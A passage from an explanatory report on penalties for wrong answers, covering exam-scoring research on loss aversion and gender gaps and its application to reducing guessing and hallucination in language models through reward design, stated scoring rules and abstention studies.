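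Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion. They too used an item response model, but combined it with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which a loss weighs more heavily than an equal gain. Even when the simulated test-takers knew the scoring rule, any penalty lowered their scores more than it should have. More severe penalties also hurt test-makers by making the estimated scores more biased, more variable and more skewed.

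Sočan (2015), in *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items*, remarks on how similar the two models are, even though their conclusions are far apart. Two differences seem to explain most of the disagreement. The first is how students behave. A penalty hides more knowledge when students leave blank more questions that they had a fair chance of getting right. The second is what counts as a good test. Espinosa and Gardeazabal weigh the harm to cautious students against the reduction in error, so a small bias can be acceptable. Someone who objects to the bias itself will always prefer no penalty, since without one nobody has a reason to leave a blank. Part of the greater variability that Budescu and Bo report may also come from the scale of the scores. In the 40-question example, a penalty of 1 would raise the guesser's standard deviation from 1.9 to 3.9 without changing how students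 rank if they all answer everything.

Whether blanks are preferable to guesses also depends on the length of the test. Direr (2025), in *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*, looked for the combination of marks for wrong answers and blanks that minimises the mean squared difference between score and ability. Wrong guesses add noise, which averages out over a long test, but blanks conceal differences in partial knowledge however long the test is. In the 40-question example without a penalty, luck moves the guesser's percentage score by about 4.8 points. On a test four times as long with the same share of known answers, luck would move the score by about 2.4 points. If blanks introduced a fixed error of 3 points, they would be preferable to guesses on the shorter test but not on the longer one.

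Direr therefore finds that a blank should earn marks on a short test and lose marks on a very long one. According to *How to score a multiple choice test?*, a summary from the Paris School of Economics, encouraging everyone to answer becomes efficient when a test has more than 80 questions. The summary also reports that a test using either number-right or formula scoring would need about 30% more questions on average to be as accurate as one scored with the best marking scheme, so a 40-question test would need about 52. Loss aversion is harmful in Budescu and Bo's model but generally helpful in Direr's, because it leads weaker students to abstain without much reward.

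All three results come from simulated test-takers. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, used results from the Turkish university entrance exam, a high-stakes test that deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. They had no record of answers to individual questions, so they inferred how readily students skipped from the pattern of total scores, since skipping makes some totals much more common than others. They then simulated other penalties and reported on VoxEU, an economics site, that raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 improved the selection of able students about as much as lengthening the exam from 45 questions to 70, with little added bias from differences in attitudes to risk. This supports Espinosa and Gardeazabal. But no students took the exam with the larger penalty, and the prediction depends on them reacting to the loss of a whole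 point much as they do to the loss of a quarter.

In his own simulation, Sočan gave three-option tests to a million artificial examinees, some more cautious than others. When they could leave blanks, formula scores tracked their true knowledge better than number-right scores did, especially on the longer test of 50 questions. The two scores were equally good when examinees had to answer every question. But comparisons like this need care, because he scored the same answer sheets both ways, and real students wouldn't leave the same blanks if they knew that blanks would lower their number-right scores.

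Penalties for guessing have mostly had small measured effects in real exams. According to Frary, research by 1988 had shown no consistent advantage or disadvantage from formula scoring. Few students are completely ignorant about many questions on an ordinary test, and some who are will guess despite the penalty. Frary would consider formula scoring mainly for very hard tests with a low pass mark and for tests that most people can't finish in time, where students would otherwise fill in the last answers at random. Both involve a lot of blind guessing. Even there, he wanted evidence that scores improved enough to justify the harm to students who abstain too often or run out of time deciding whether to guess.

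### From exams to language models

An exam penalty helps measure what a student knows. Wrong answers on an exam mislead no one, and the examiner cares about them only as evidence of that knowledge. A training reward is meant to shape how a model behaves later, when people may act on its answers. A formula that is right for one purpose can therefore be useless for the other.

For the birthday question at the start of the report, with its 365 possible answers, formula scoring sets the penalty at 1/364 so that a blind guess earns nothing on average, which is all an examiner needs. But a model that can narrow the date down to ten days still gains almost 0.1 points on average by guessing, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. To discourage such guesses, a developer needs a penalty above 1/9. If a false birthday does as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 1.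 The penalty has to be based on the harm mistakes do, which doesn't depend on the number of possible answers.

The exam formula does, though, give developers who train on multiple-choice questions a useful minimum penalty. With four options, a model that can judge its chances always has an answer with at least a 0.25 probability of being correct, so a penalty below 1/3 never makes abstaining better. If the model can rule out one option, the minimum rises to 1/2, and if it can rule out two, the minimum rises to 1. A penalty that looks strict on open-ended questions may therefore produce hardly any abstentions on multiple-choice ones.

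When a student leaves a question blank despite having a 40% chance of being right, the test misses something the student knows, but a model that abstains with the same chance under a penalty of 3 is doing what the developer wanted. The case for number-right scoring rests largely on the student's situation, so it gives no reason to use accuracy-only rewards in training. A penalty in training also doesn't need to make individual scores more precise. Noise from lucky guesses can slow learning, but it tends to average out over many sampled responses, whereas a reward that favours guessing consistently pushes the model towards guessing.

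Measurement error matters more for benchmarks, although many are large enough to keep it small. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the standard deviation in a model's accuracy due to luck is at most about 0.8 percentage points. On a set of 40 problems, it can be as much as 8. Accuracy alone is enough to rank models by knowledge on a large benchmark if every model answers every question. When some models abstain and others don't, accuracy reflects both knowledge and willingness to guess, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. One run of a benchmark can measure knowledge by telling every model to guess, and a second run that penalizes wrong answers can measure how well each model decides when to answer.

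## Risk aversion and differences between groups of test-takers

The thresholds so far are for a test-taker who cares only about the average number of points. Many people are also loss-averse, and when there is a penalty for wrong answers, they skip some questions that they would gain by answering. Some people are more loss-averse than others, so two students who know the same amount can get different scores.

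### How loss aversion moves the threshold

Suppose a lost point weighs k times as much as a gained one (k is now a weight, not the number of options). With a penalty of L, answering is worth p − (1 − p)kL to the student, which is better than a blank when

p > kL/(1 + kL).

This is the ordinary threshold with kL in place of L. On a four-option question with the usual penalty of 1/3, a student with k = 1 should answer whenever p is above 0.25. For a student with k = 2, kL is 2/3 and the threshold rises to 0.40. This student leaves a blank whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.40, although answering would gain (4p − 1)/3 points on average. The average gain rises from zero at p = 0.25 to 0.2 points at p = 0.40, so a student who leaves ten blanks spread evenly over the range gives up about one point.

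An examiner who knows k can restore the intended threshold by dividing the penalty by it, since k × L/k = L. For k = 2, the corrected penalty is 1/6. The correction works only for students with that value of k, as these thresholds show:

| Weight on losses (k) | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With a penalty of 1/6, a student who isn't loss-averse gains an eighth of a point on average from every blind guess, while a student with k = 3 still leaves too many blanks. Larger penalties have the same problem. If an examiner wants a threshold of 0.75 and halves the penalty from 3 to 1.5 to suit students with k = 2, students with k = 1 will answer when they are only 60% sure. Because k multiplies the penalty, only a penalty of 0 gives everyone the same threshold.

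A risk-averse student, in the economist's sense, prefers a guaranteed score to a gamble with the same average, typically because each additional point is worth a little less than the one before. This also raises the threshold for answering, but the effect depends on the student's position. Someone who expects to fall just short of a pass mark has little to lose and may gamble freely.

Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2020), in *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, tested whether loss aversion predicts whether students leave questions blank in a real exam. More than 650 students in an introductory economics course chose between lotteries in a classroom experiment that measured each student's loss aversion. About three months later they took an exam of 30 four-option questions, with 3 points for a right answer, 1 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Compared with a blank, a right answer gains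 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so L is 1/2 and the threshold is k/(k + 2), which is 1/3 for a student with k = 1 and 1/2 for one with k = 2.

The more loss-averse students left more questions blank and scored lower, while risk aversion had no significant effect. But loss-averse students might also be weaker students, and the only measure of ability was a short reasoning test. Karle and colleagues split the sample by subject. Among business and economics students, who tended to answer every question, the link between loss aversion and lower scores seemed to reflect ability. They found evidence that loss aversion itself lowered scores among students from other subjects.

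### Misjudging the chance of being right

Overconfidence is a separate problem because it changes a person's estimate of p, not the threshold they compare it with. With a penalty of 1, someone who always overestimates p by 0.2 answers whenever the true p is above 0.3 instead of 0.5. With a penalty of 3, they answer whenever it is above 0.55 instead of 0.75. Raising the penalty makes an overconfident person answer less often, but still more often than is best under the new penalty.

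Loss aversion and overconfidence can cancel each other out. If the same person has k = 2, their threshold under a penalty of 1 is 0.67, which corresponds to a true chance of 0.47. They will leave an almost ideal number of blanks even though they misjudge both the odds and the stakes. To separate the two errors, an examiner needs either stated probabilities or a separate measure of attitudes to loss, such as lottery choices.

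Funk and Perrone, in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (2016), randomly varied which questions on a microeconomics exam carried a penalty for wrong answers, for more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women guessed less than men when there was a penalty, yet they outscored men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. The women had higher average ability, which could explain some of this. Karle and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that students underestimated how hard the questions were. Reluctance to answer can help people who are overconfident.

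### Penalising errors or rewarding blanks

If a right answer earns one point, a student who maximises average points should answer when their chance of being right is above 0.25, whether a wrong answer loses 1/3 of a point or a blank earns 1/4. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2013) showed in *Do students behave rationally in multiple-choice tests?* that risk-averse students leave more blanks under the penalty than under the credit. Answering is riskier under the penalty because a right and a wrong answer differ by 4/3 points, compared with 1 point under the credit.

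Their field experiment compared scoring rules in real multiple-choice exams. The differences in students' behaviour were consistent with risk aversion, and the number of blanks also depended on knowledge and gender. An earlier paper, *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, states that an examiner can modify the rule that rewards blanks and the rule that penalises wrong answers so that they are equivalent even for risk-averse students. One way is to make every answer sheet earn the same total under both. A right answer earns 4/3 points, a blank 1/3 and a wrong answer 0, and the examiner subtracts 1/3 of a point per question at the end. A student who cares only about the total then faces the same choices as under the penalty.

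For loss-averse students, the effect of giving credit for blanks depends on what they count as a loss. If they compare each outcome with zero points, the credit removes losses, and the threshold for a student with k = 2 returns to 0.25. If they compare it with the score for a blank, as Karle and colleagues assume, a wrong answer is a loss under either rule and the threshold stays at 0.40.

### Blanks left by men and women

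Most of the research on unequal effects compares men and women. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2014) gave 406 men and women in the Boston area practice questions from an SAT history test. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers, but women answered significantly fewer questions than men when there was one, although the two groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap, and emphasising that the test was an evaluation did not change it. Baldiga also collected participants' answers to the questions they had first skipped, and found that among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

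The same pattern appears in contests and admissions exams, where the stakes are higher than in a laboratory test. *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019; journal version 2021) reports the largest experiment, which covers 9,906 tests from a regional mathematics contest held in Madrid in 2016, 2017 and 2018 for students aged 10 to 17. Each test had 25 five-option questions, with 5 points for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A blank earned 0 on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12. The confidence threshold for answering the last 12 was therefore 1/5, which is the chance that a blind guess is right.

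| Average per test | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks, first 13 questions (no credit) | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Blanks, last 12 questions (credit of 1 point) | 4.51 | 5.40 |
| Points, first 13 questions (maximum 65) | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Points, last 12 questions (maximum 60) | 23.3 | 20.7 |

After adjusting for school, age group, school grades and experience of the contest, girls left 0.17 standard deviations more blanks than boys when blanks earned nothing, and the gap grew by 0.14 when blanks earned credit. Girls scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than boys in the first part, and this gap widened by about 0.04 in the second. They also fell about ten more places in a ranking of roughly 1,000.

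The averages suggest that the credit lowered both groups' scores. If the two parts were equally hard, as the organisers intended, boys and girls would both have scored about four points more by answering the last 12 questions as freely as the first 13. The raw gap per question barely changed, from 0.23 points in the first part to 0.22 in the second. But scores were closer together in the second part, so a gap of the same size made a larger difference in rank.

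Iriberri and Rey-Biel ruled out several other explanations. In the three previous contests, when the same rule applied to the whole test, girls didn't fall behind in the second half. The extra blanks were as common on questions 14 to 19 as on 20 to 25, so running out of time doesn't explain them. The credit had a larger effect, 0.33 standard deviations, among students who left nothing blank in the first part and so had probably understood the rules. The effect was also concentrated among stronger students.

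Their explanation of the gap is less well supported. They conclude that risk aversion accounts for most of it, because the effect of the credit is no longer significant once they control for risk attitudes. But they measured risk attitudes by asking students, after the test, how sure they had been before answering when a blank earned a point. That is close to asking how many questions they had skipped, so it was bound to explain much of the gap. The measure also reflects confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Baldiga's measure came from a different part of her experiment and explained less.

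*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) compares results from Chile's national university entrance exam before and after it stopped penalising wrong answers. The change reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed gender gaps in scores, mainly among high scorers and in mathematics, social science and chemistry. In Karle and colleagues' exam, the gender gap shrank substantially the next year, when blanks no longer earned a point. Comparisons across years can pick up other changes, but these results agree with the randomised experiments.

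A smaller change may help only some people. Díez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, studied a high-stakes professional exam before and after it reduced the number of options per question. The reduction made blind guesses more likely to succeed, so that on average they neither gained nor lost marks. Women answered fewer questions than men, and the change closed this gap only among candidates who answered most of the questions.

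### How much the gap matters

The studies mostly find that penalties for wrong answers and credit for blanks make women leave more questions blank than men, but researchers disagree about the consequences. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral exam must score blanks and wrong answers alike, while Akyol and colleagues defend penalties using evidence from the Turkish entrance exam.

A risk-neutral student's threshold on this exam is 0.20. On VoxEU, the researchers estimate thresholds of about 0.26 for high-ability men and 0.27 for high-ability women. If loss aversion were the only reason for the higher thresholds, k would be about 1.4 for the men and 1.5 for the women. The difference between the two groups matters only on questions where the student's best option has a 0.26 to 0.27 chance of being right. Leaving such a question blank lowers the expected score by only about 0.08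 points.

They then simulated the exam without a penalty. Men made up 55.9% of the candidates but 60.1% of the top 5% with the penalty in place. Removing it raised women's share of the top 5% from 39.9% to 40.2%. In the 2016 working paper, they call this increase "not trivial" at the most selective institutions, but attribute only about a tenth of the gender gap to attitudes to risk. They weigh the increase against the gain in accuracy from penalties, which improves the selection of able students.

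Part of the disagreement may arise because Akyol and colleagues estimated these thresholds from candidates on the social-science track. They chose that track because students often have partial knowledge of its questions, whereas they usually either solve a mathematics problem or don't. Saygin and Atwater (2021), in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, found the gap in Turkey on the quantitative track. Estimates from social-science students could therefore understate the effect elsewhere, which would fit the results from the Madrid contest and from mathematics in Chile.

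The studies also differ on who loses most. The effects in Madrid and Chile were concentrated among strong candidates, but Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) concluded that the women who would answer more questions in Spain's medical residency exam probably wouldn't be the top scorers. The harm to average scores looks small when the penalty only cancels the gain from blind guessing, but it can still matter when a few places in a ranking decide who gets in. A larger penalty would probably widen the gap, since k multiplies the examiner's penalty.

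### Risk attitudes in language models

Reinforcement learning on expected reward is risk-neutral in principle, so the developer doesn't need to divide the penalty by k. The penalties and credits that Espinosa and Gardeazabal distinguish then differ only in the scale of the rewards.

When a model only reads about a penalty in its prompt, its choices may reflect how people write about risk. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) proposes that models acquired human biases along with human language. It tested five models on a range of scenarios and found that their appetite for risk varied with the wording.

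To estimate k, which these papers usually write as λ, researchers offer a model lotteries and see which it accepts. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), for example, the possible gain is always $6 and the possible loss varies. If a model accepts a possible loss of $4 but not $5, its k is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35. Lotteries with only losses don't work as well because, as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out, researchers can estimate only the product of loss aversion and how decisively a model chooses between options, not each separately.

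*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found values of k between 0.88 and 1.59 across nine models, compared with about 2 in people. The table shows thresholds calculated from some of the paper's figures.

| | k | Threshold, L = 1 | Threshold, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the nine models | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Highest of the nine models | 1.59 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
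| People, recent meta-analysis | 1.96 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| People, classic estimate | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

For gpt-5-nano, k was between 1.005 and 1.04, which would hardly move the threshold. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models 50/50 gambles between a gain and a loss, and found k close to 1 for versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found fairly consistent risk aversion, slightly weaker than in people, but k was above 1 in some models and below 1 in others. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) showed that models' risk attitudes can be changed by steering them.

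Choosing between lotteries with known odds is easier than judging one's own chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested both skills together by offering models contracts to write short programs. Each contract paid $1 for working code and charged $1 for code that failed. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Each model saw 512 sequences of nine contracts and could do half the tasks on average. A model that maximised average profit would accept whenever its chance of success was above 0.5.

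The decisions closely followed a threshold that implied risk aversion in every model. The models still accepted too many contracts because their stated chances of success were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at almost the same rate despite repeated failures, and its average profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do.

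This may not have been risk aversion in the human sense, for two reasons. The prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to take past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so they may have been following instructions. Barkan and colleagues also calculated risk aversion from the models' stated probabilities, which were inflated. If a model states 0.8 for tasks that it completes half the time, declining everything below 0.8 is what a risk-neutral contractor would do. In addition, the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they are now old.

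For a developer, overconfidence looks like a bigger problem than loss aversion. Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering almost everything even when the prompt announced a large penalty, whereas loss aversion would make them abstain too much.

### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

Models with the same knowledge can differ in how readily they answer. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that in a gambling task that showed the odds, Claude consistently bet more than 60% of its points, while GPT generally bet less than 50%. People raised their bets as the odds improved, but the models adjusted their bets much less.

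The effect on a benchmark can be large. Suppose three models have the same probabilities of being correct, from 0.98 to 0.10, on the ten questions used earlier to compare penalties. The first answers only when its probability is above 0.86, the threshold for k = 2 and a penalty of 3. The second answers above 0.75 and the third above 0.60.

| | Answers above 0.86 | Answers above 0.75 | Answers above 0.60 |
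|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Expected right answers | 2.85 | 4.50 | 5.20 |
| Expected wrong answers | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score with no penalty | 2.85 | 4.50 | 5.20 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 2.70 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the model that answers most readily seems almost twice as knowledgeable as the most cautious one. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the model whose threshold matches the penalty, at 0.75, scores highest, and the scores are much closer together. Answering or skipping a question near the threshold makes little difference to the expected score, which is also why small differences in caution lower Turkish students' scores so little. A single model can also be more cautious in one language or on one topic than another.

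Exam researchers make a similar mistake when they use the number of right answers to measure ability on tests that penalize wrong ones. Akyol and colleagues simulated men and women of equal, average ability who differed only in their attitudes to risk. The men got 1.8% more questions right under the Turkish rule and 5.1% more under the harsher Finnish one, so a standard statistical model that ignores skipping would have given them higher ability estimates.

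## Telling the model the scoring rule

The penalty for a wrong answer on a benchmark is usually in the scoring code, not in the question, so a model guesses or abstains in the same way whether a mistake loses no points or nine. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the question, an approach they call an "open rubric". For a threshold of 0.75, the added text instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and offers 75% credit for abstaining. When there is no penalty, the text instructs the model never to abstain and to make its best guess.

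Students know when they are taking an exam and how it will be marked, and they guess more there than in everyday life. Accuracy-only benchmarks keep models "always in exam mode", as Kalai and colleagues put it. With a stated rule, a model can guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, so a cautious model no longer has to lose on accuracy. GPT-5-mini, for example, overtook o4-mini when both were told to guess. The rule also sets how serious a mistake is in the test, so graders don't have to judge this for each question. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such rules to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards.

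### The SimpleQA case study

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stated rules would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. They ran four frontier models from the second half of 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. The first answer is kept if they agree and replaced with "I don't know" if they don't. For rules that forbid abstaining, they used a version in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

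The table shows average points per question, first without the check and then with it.

| | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
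| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's plain accuracy, shown in the first column, but it removes many more wrong answers than right ones. The score at L = 1 is the share right minus the share wrong, which implies that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the scoring rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including L = 3 and L = 9.

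Part of this result comes from the penalty rather than from telling the model about it, since the check also wins at L = 1 when the question doesn't mention the rule (second column). Stating the rule adds a win at L = 0, but that win comes from the version that picks the better answer, so it doesn't show that withholding answers can improve accuracy.

Stating the rule helped the models even without the check. At L = 1, it raised every model's score, by between 0.03 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.20 for Grok 4. The instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 9 points. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained far too little. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below 0 without the check, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

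Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A developer could instead put one in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. But a test with a stated rule can't show whether a model recognises for itself that a mistake about an elevator's capacity is serious. The researchers suggest that tests with unstated, context-specific scores could measure that ability.

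### Raising the penalty

Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated rules. Wang and colleagues built a test, RiskEval, in which the system prompt contains a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a loss of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on three benchmarks of varying difficulty. The models had to state their confidence in each answer.

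As the penalty rose, the models' abstention rates and stated confidence both stayed nearly flat, so rising confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. To see what the models could have scored, Wang and colleagues withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold L/(1 + L). The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided scores by 1 + L, so a model that answers every question wrong scores between −0.91 and −0.99.

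| | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with a threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Across all ten models, the threshold raised the score by 0.31 to 0.69 points, but never above 0, because the models were too confident. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. GPT-5-nano came closest to 0, probably because its confidence was so low that the threshold withheld almost all its answers. The threshold is at least 0.91 at these penalties. On GPQA Diamond, a somewhat easier science test, the threshold added only 0.02 to 0.16 points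 when averaged over all penalties, small and large.

The prompt may have encouraged answering, since it asked for a "best answer" and left the model to work out the confidence threshold from the points. But Wang and colleagues also tried a version that told models to abstain if they weren't confident enough, and it made almost no difference.

*I-CALM* varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. The researchers told GPT-5 mini different payoffs on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. When the model abstained, they asked for its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a right one. The thresholds below are calculated from these payoffs.

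| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Best threshold | Mistakes withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never answer | 78% | 68% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.014 | 40% | 94% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 should have made the model abstain on nearly every question, but it had no visible effect. Multiplying the credit for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, though smaller than it should have been, since even a certain right answer then earns 39 points less than "I don't know". The change in credit is easier to act on because the model only has to compare 40 with 1, whereas to respond to the penalty it has to notice that it is less than 99.4% sure.

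Instructions without numbers also made GPT-5 mini abstain more, though less than moderate payoffs did. The full *I-CALM* prompt combines payoffs, a request that the model state its confidence, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With all three, the model answered 56% of the questions. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles. Without the confidence request, it answered only 25% and became worse at choosing which answers to withhold.

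### One line about abstaining

If wording matters this much, a rise in abstention under a stated rule may have little to do with the rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the rule from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each saved at three stages of post-training, for twelve versions in all. Each version answered short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' exact wording. In half the conditions, the prompt also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

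At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table gives the average abstention rate for the twelve models and the rates for three larger models.

| | No line, t = 0.5 | No line, t = 0.9 | With line, t = 0.5 | With line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve small versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
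| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

Once the small versions were abstaining more than 90% of the time, they had little room to abstain more. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had plenty of room to increase their abstention, but it rose by only about three points. Adding the line without a scoring rule also raised average abstention in the small versions, from 4% to 54%. Paraphrases of the rule at a threshold of 0.75 produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

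A model can abstain at the same rate at every threshold without ignoring the threshold. If it puts its chance of being right below 0.5 on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly every question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions at one threshold, and when forced to answer those questions it was right on only 32%. Without the extra line, however, the small versions made choices that no fixed set of beliefs could justify. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 shouldn't answer it at 0.9, yet reversals of this kind affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for the worst version. Moon notes that reading a different threshold might change a model's estimate of its chances, and that some reversals could be noise.

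### Whether confidence controls abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that models' decisions to abstain are related to how sure they are. They turned SimpleQA into a test with four options per question and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions again, adding a fifth option for abstaining and advice to be careful. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of 1,000 questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or subject matter did.

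That is a correlation, so the researchers also changed confidence directly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They calculated the difference between its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model act as if it were more confident, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model abstained about 28% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Roughly two-thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers, and about a quarter came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence.

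Models can use confidence to decide whether to answer, but that doesn't mean they can compare it with a threshold stated in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but its cut-off was in the wrong place. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of about 46% it was already as likely to abstain as to answer. The accuracy of its answers rose by only about one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the threshold.

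Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the same instructions, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made the model abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. This was enough to study how the model uses confidence once it abstains. But a developer who writes one prompt without testing alternatives could easily end up with one that the model hardly responds to.

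### Giving the model the probability

Moon tested the comparison with the threshold more directly by giving the model the probability that its answer was correct, so it didn't have to estimate it. The prompt contained the model's earlier answer to a question, this probability and the scoring rule, and the model had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 80%, for instance, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. At 95%, it should give the answer at both thresholds.

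Each model's score was the drop in its tendency to answer between those two thresholds in cases where the rule called for a change, minus the drop in cases where it didn't. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The twelve small versions averaged 0.037.

They did better when the prompt described a quiz question without including the actual question or answer, averaging 0.18. Moon reports that Wu and colleagues found something similar in 2025. Frontier models made better choices when the researchers posed the decision alone, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Models may therefore have less trouble with the arithmetic itself than with doing it while answering a question.

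Larger models did better on the probe, but the improvement didn't carry over to ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a smaller set of 20 probe questions, yet their abstention rose by only three points in the table above. Some small models' responses also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the probability in the prompt, so the probe didn't fully isolate how they compared that probability with the threshold.

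Software can compare the model's confidence with the threshold instead. Moon asked each model in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". A calibration step adjusted these probabilities to match how often the answers were right, and a program withheld every answer whose adjusted probability was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the twelve versions answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 0.75 they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 0.9 they answered 4% and got 89% right. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered between 7% and 9% at every threshold.

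The program's advantage in score was clear at 0.5, inconclusive at 0.75 and very small at 0.9. It also depended on having marked answers to similar questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied the result to PopQA, the program let through too many answers at 0.75 and scored below always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and applying the result to TriviaQA made the program too cautious, but it still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5.

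### Training a model to follow the threshold

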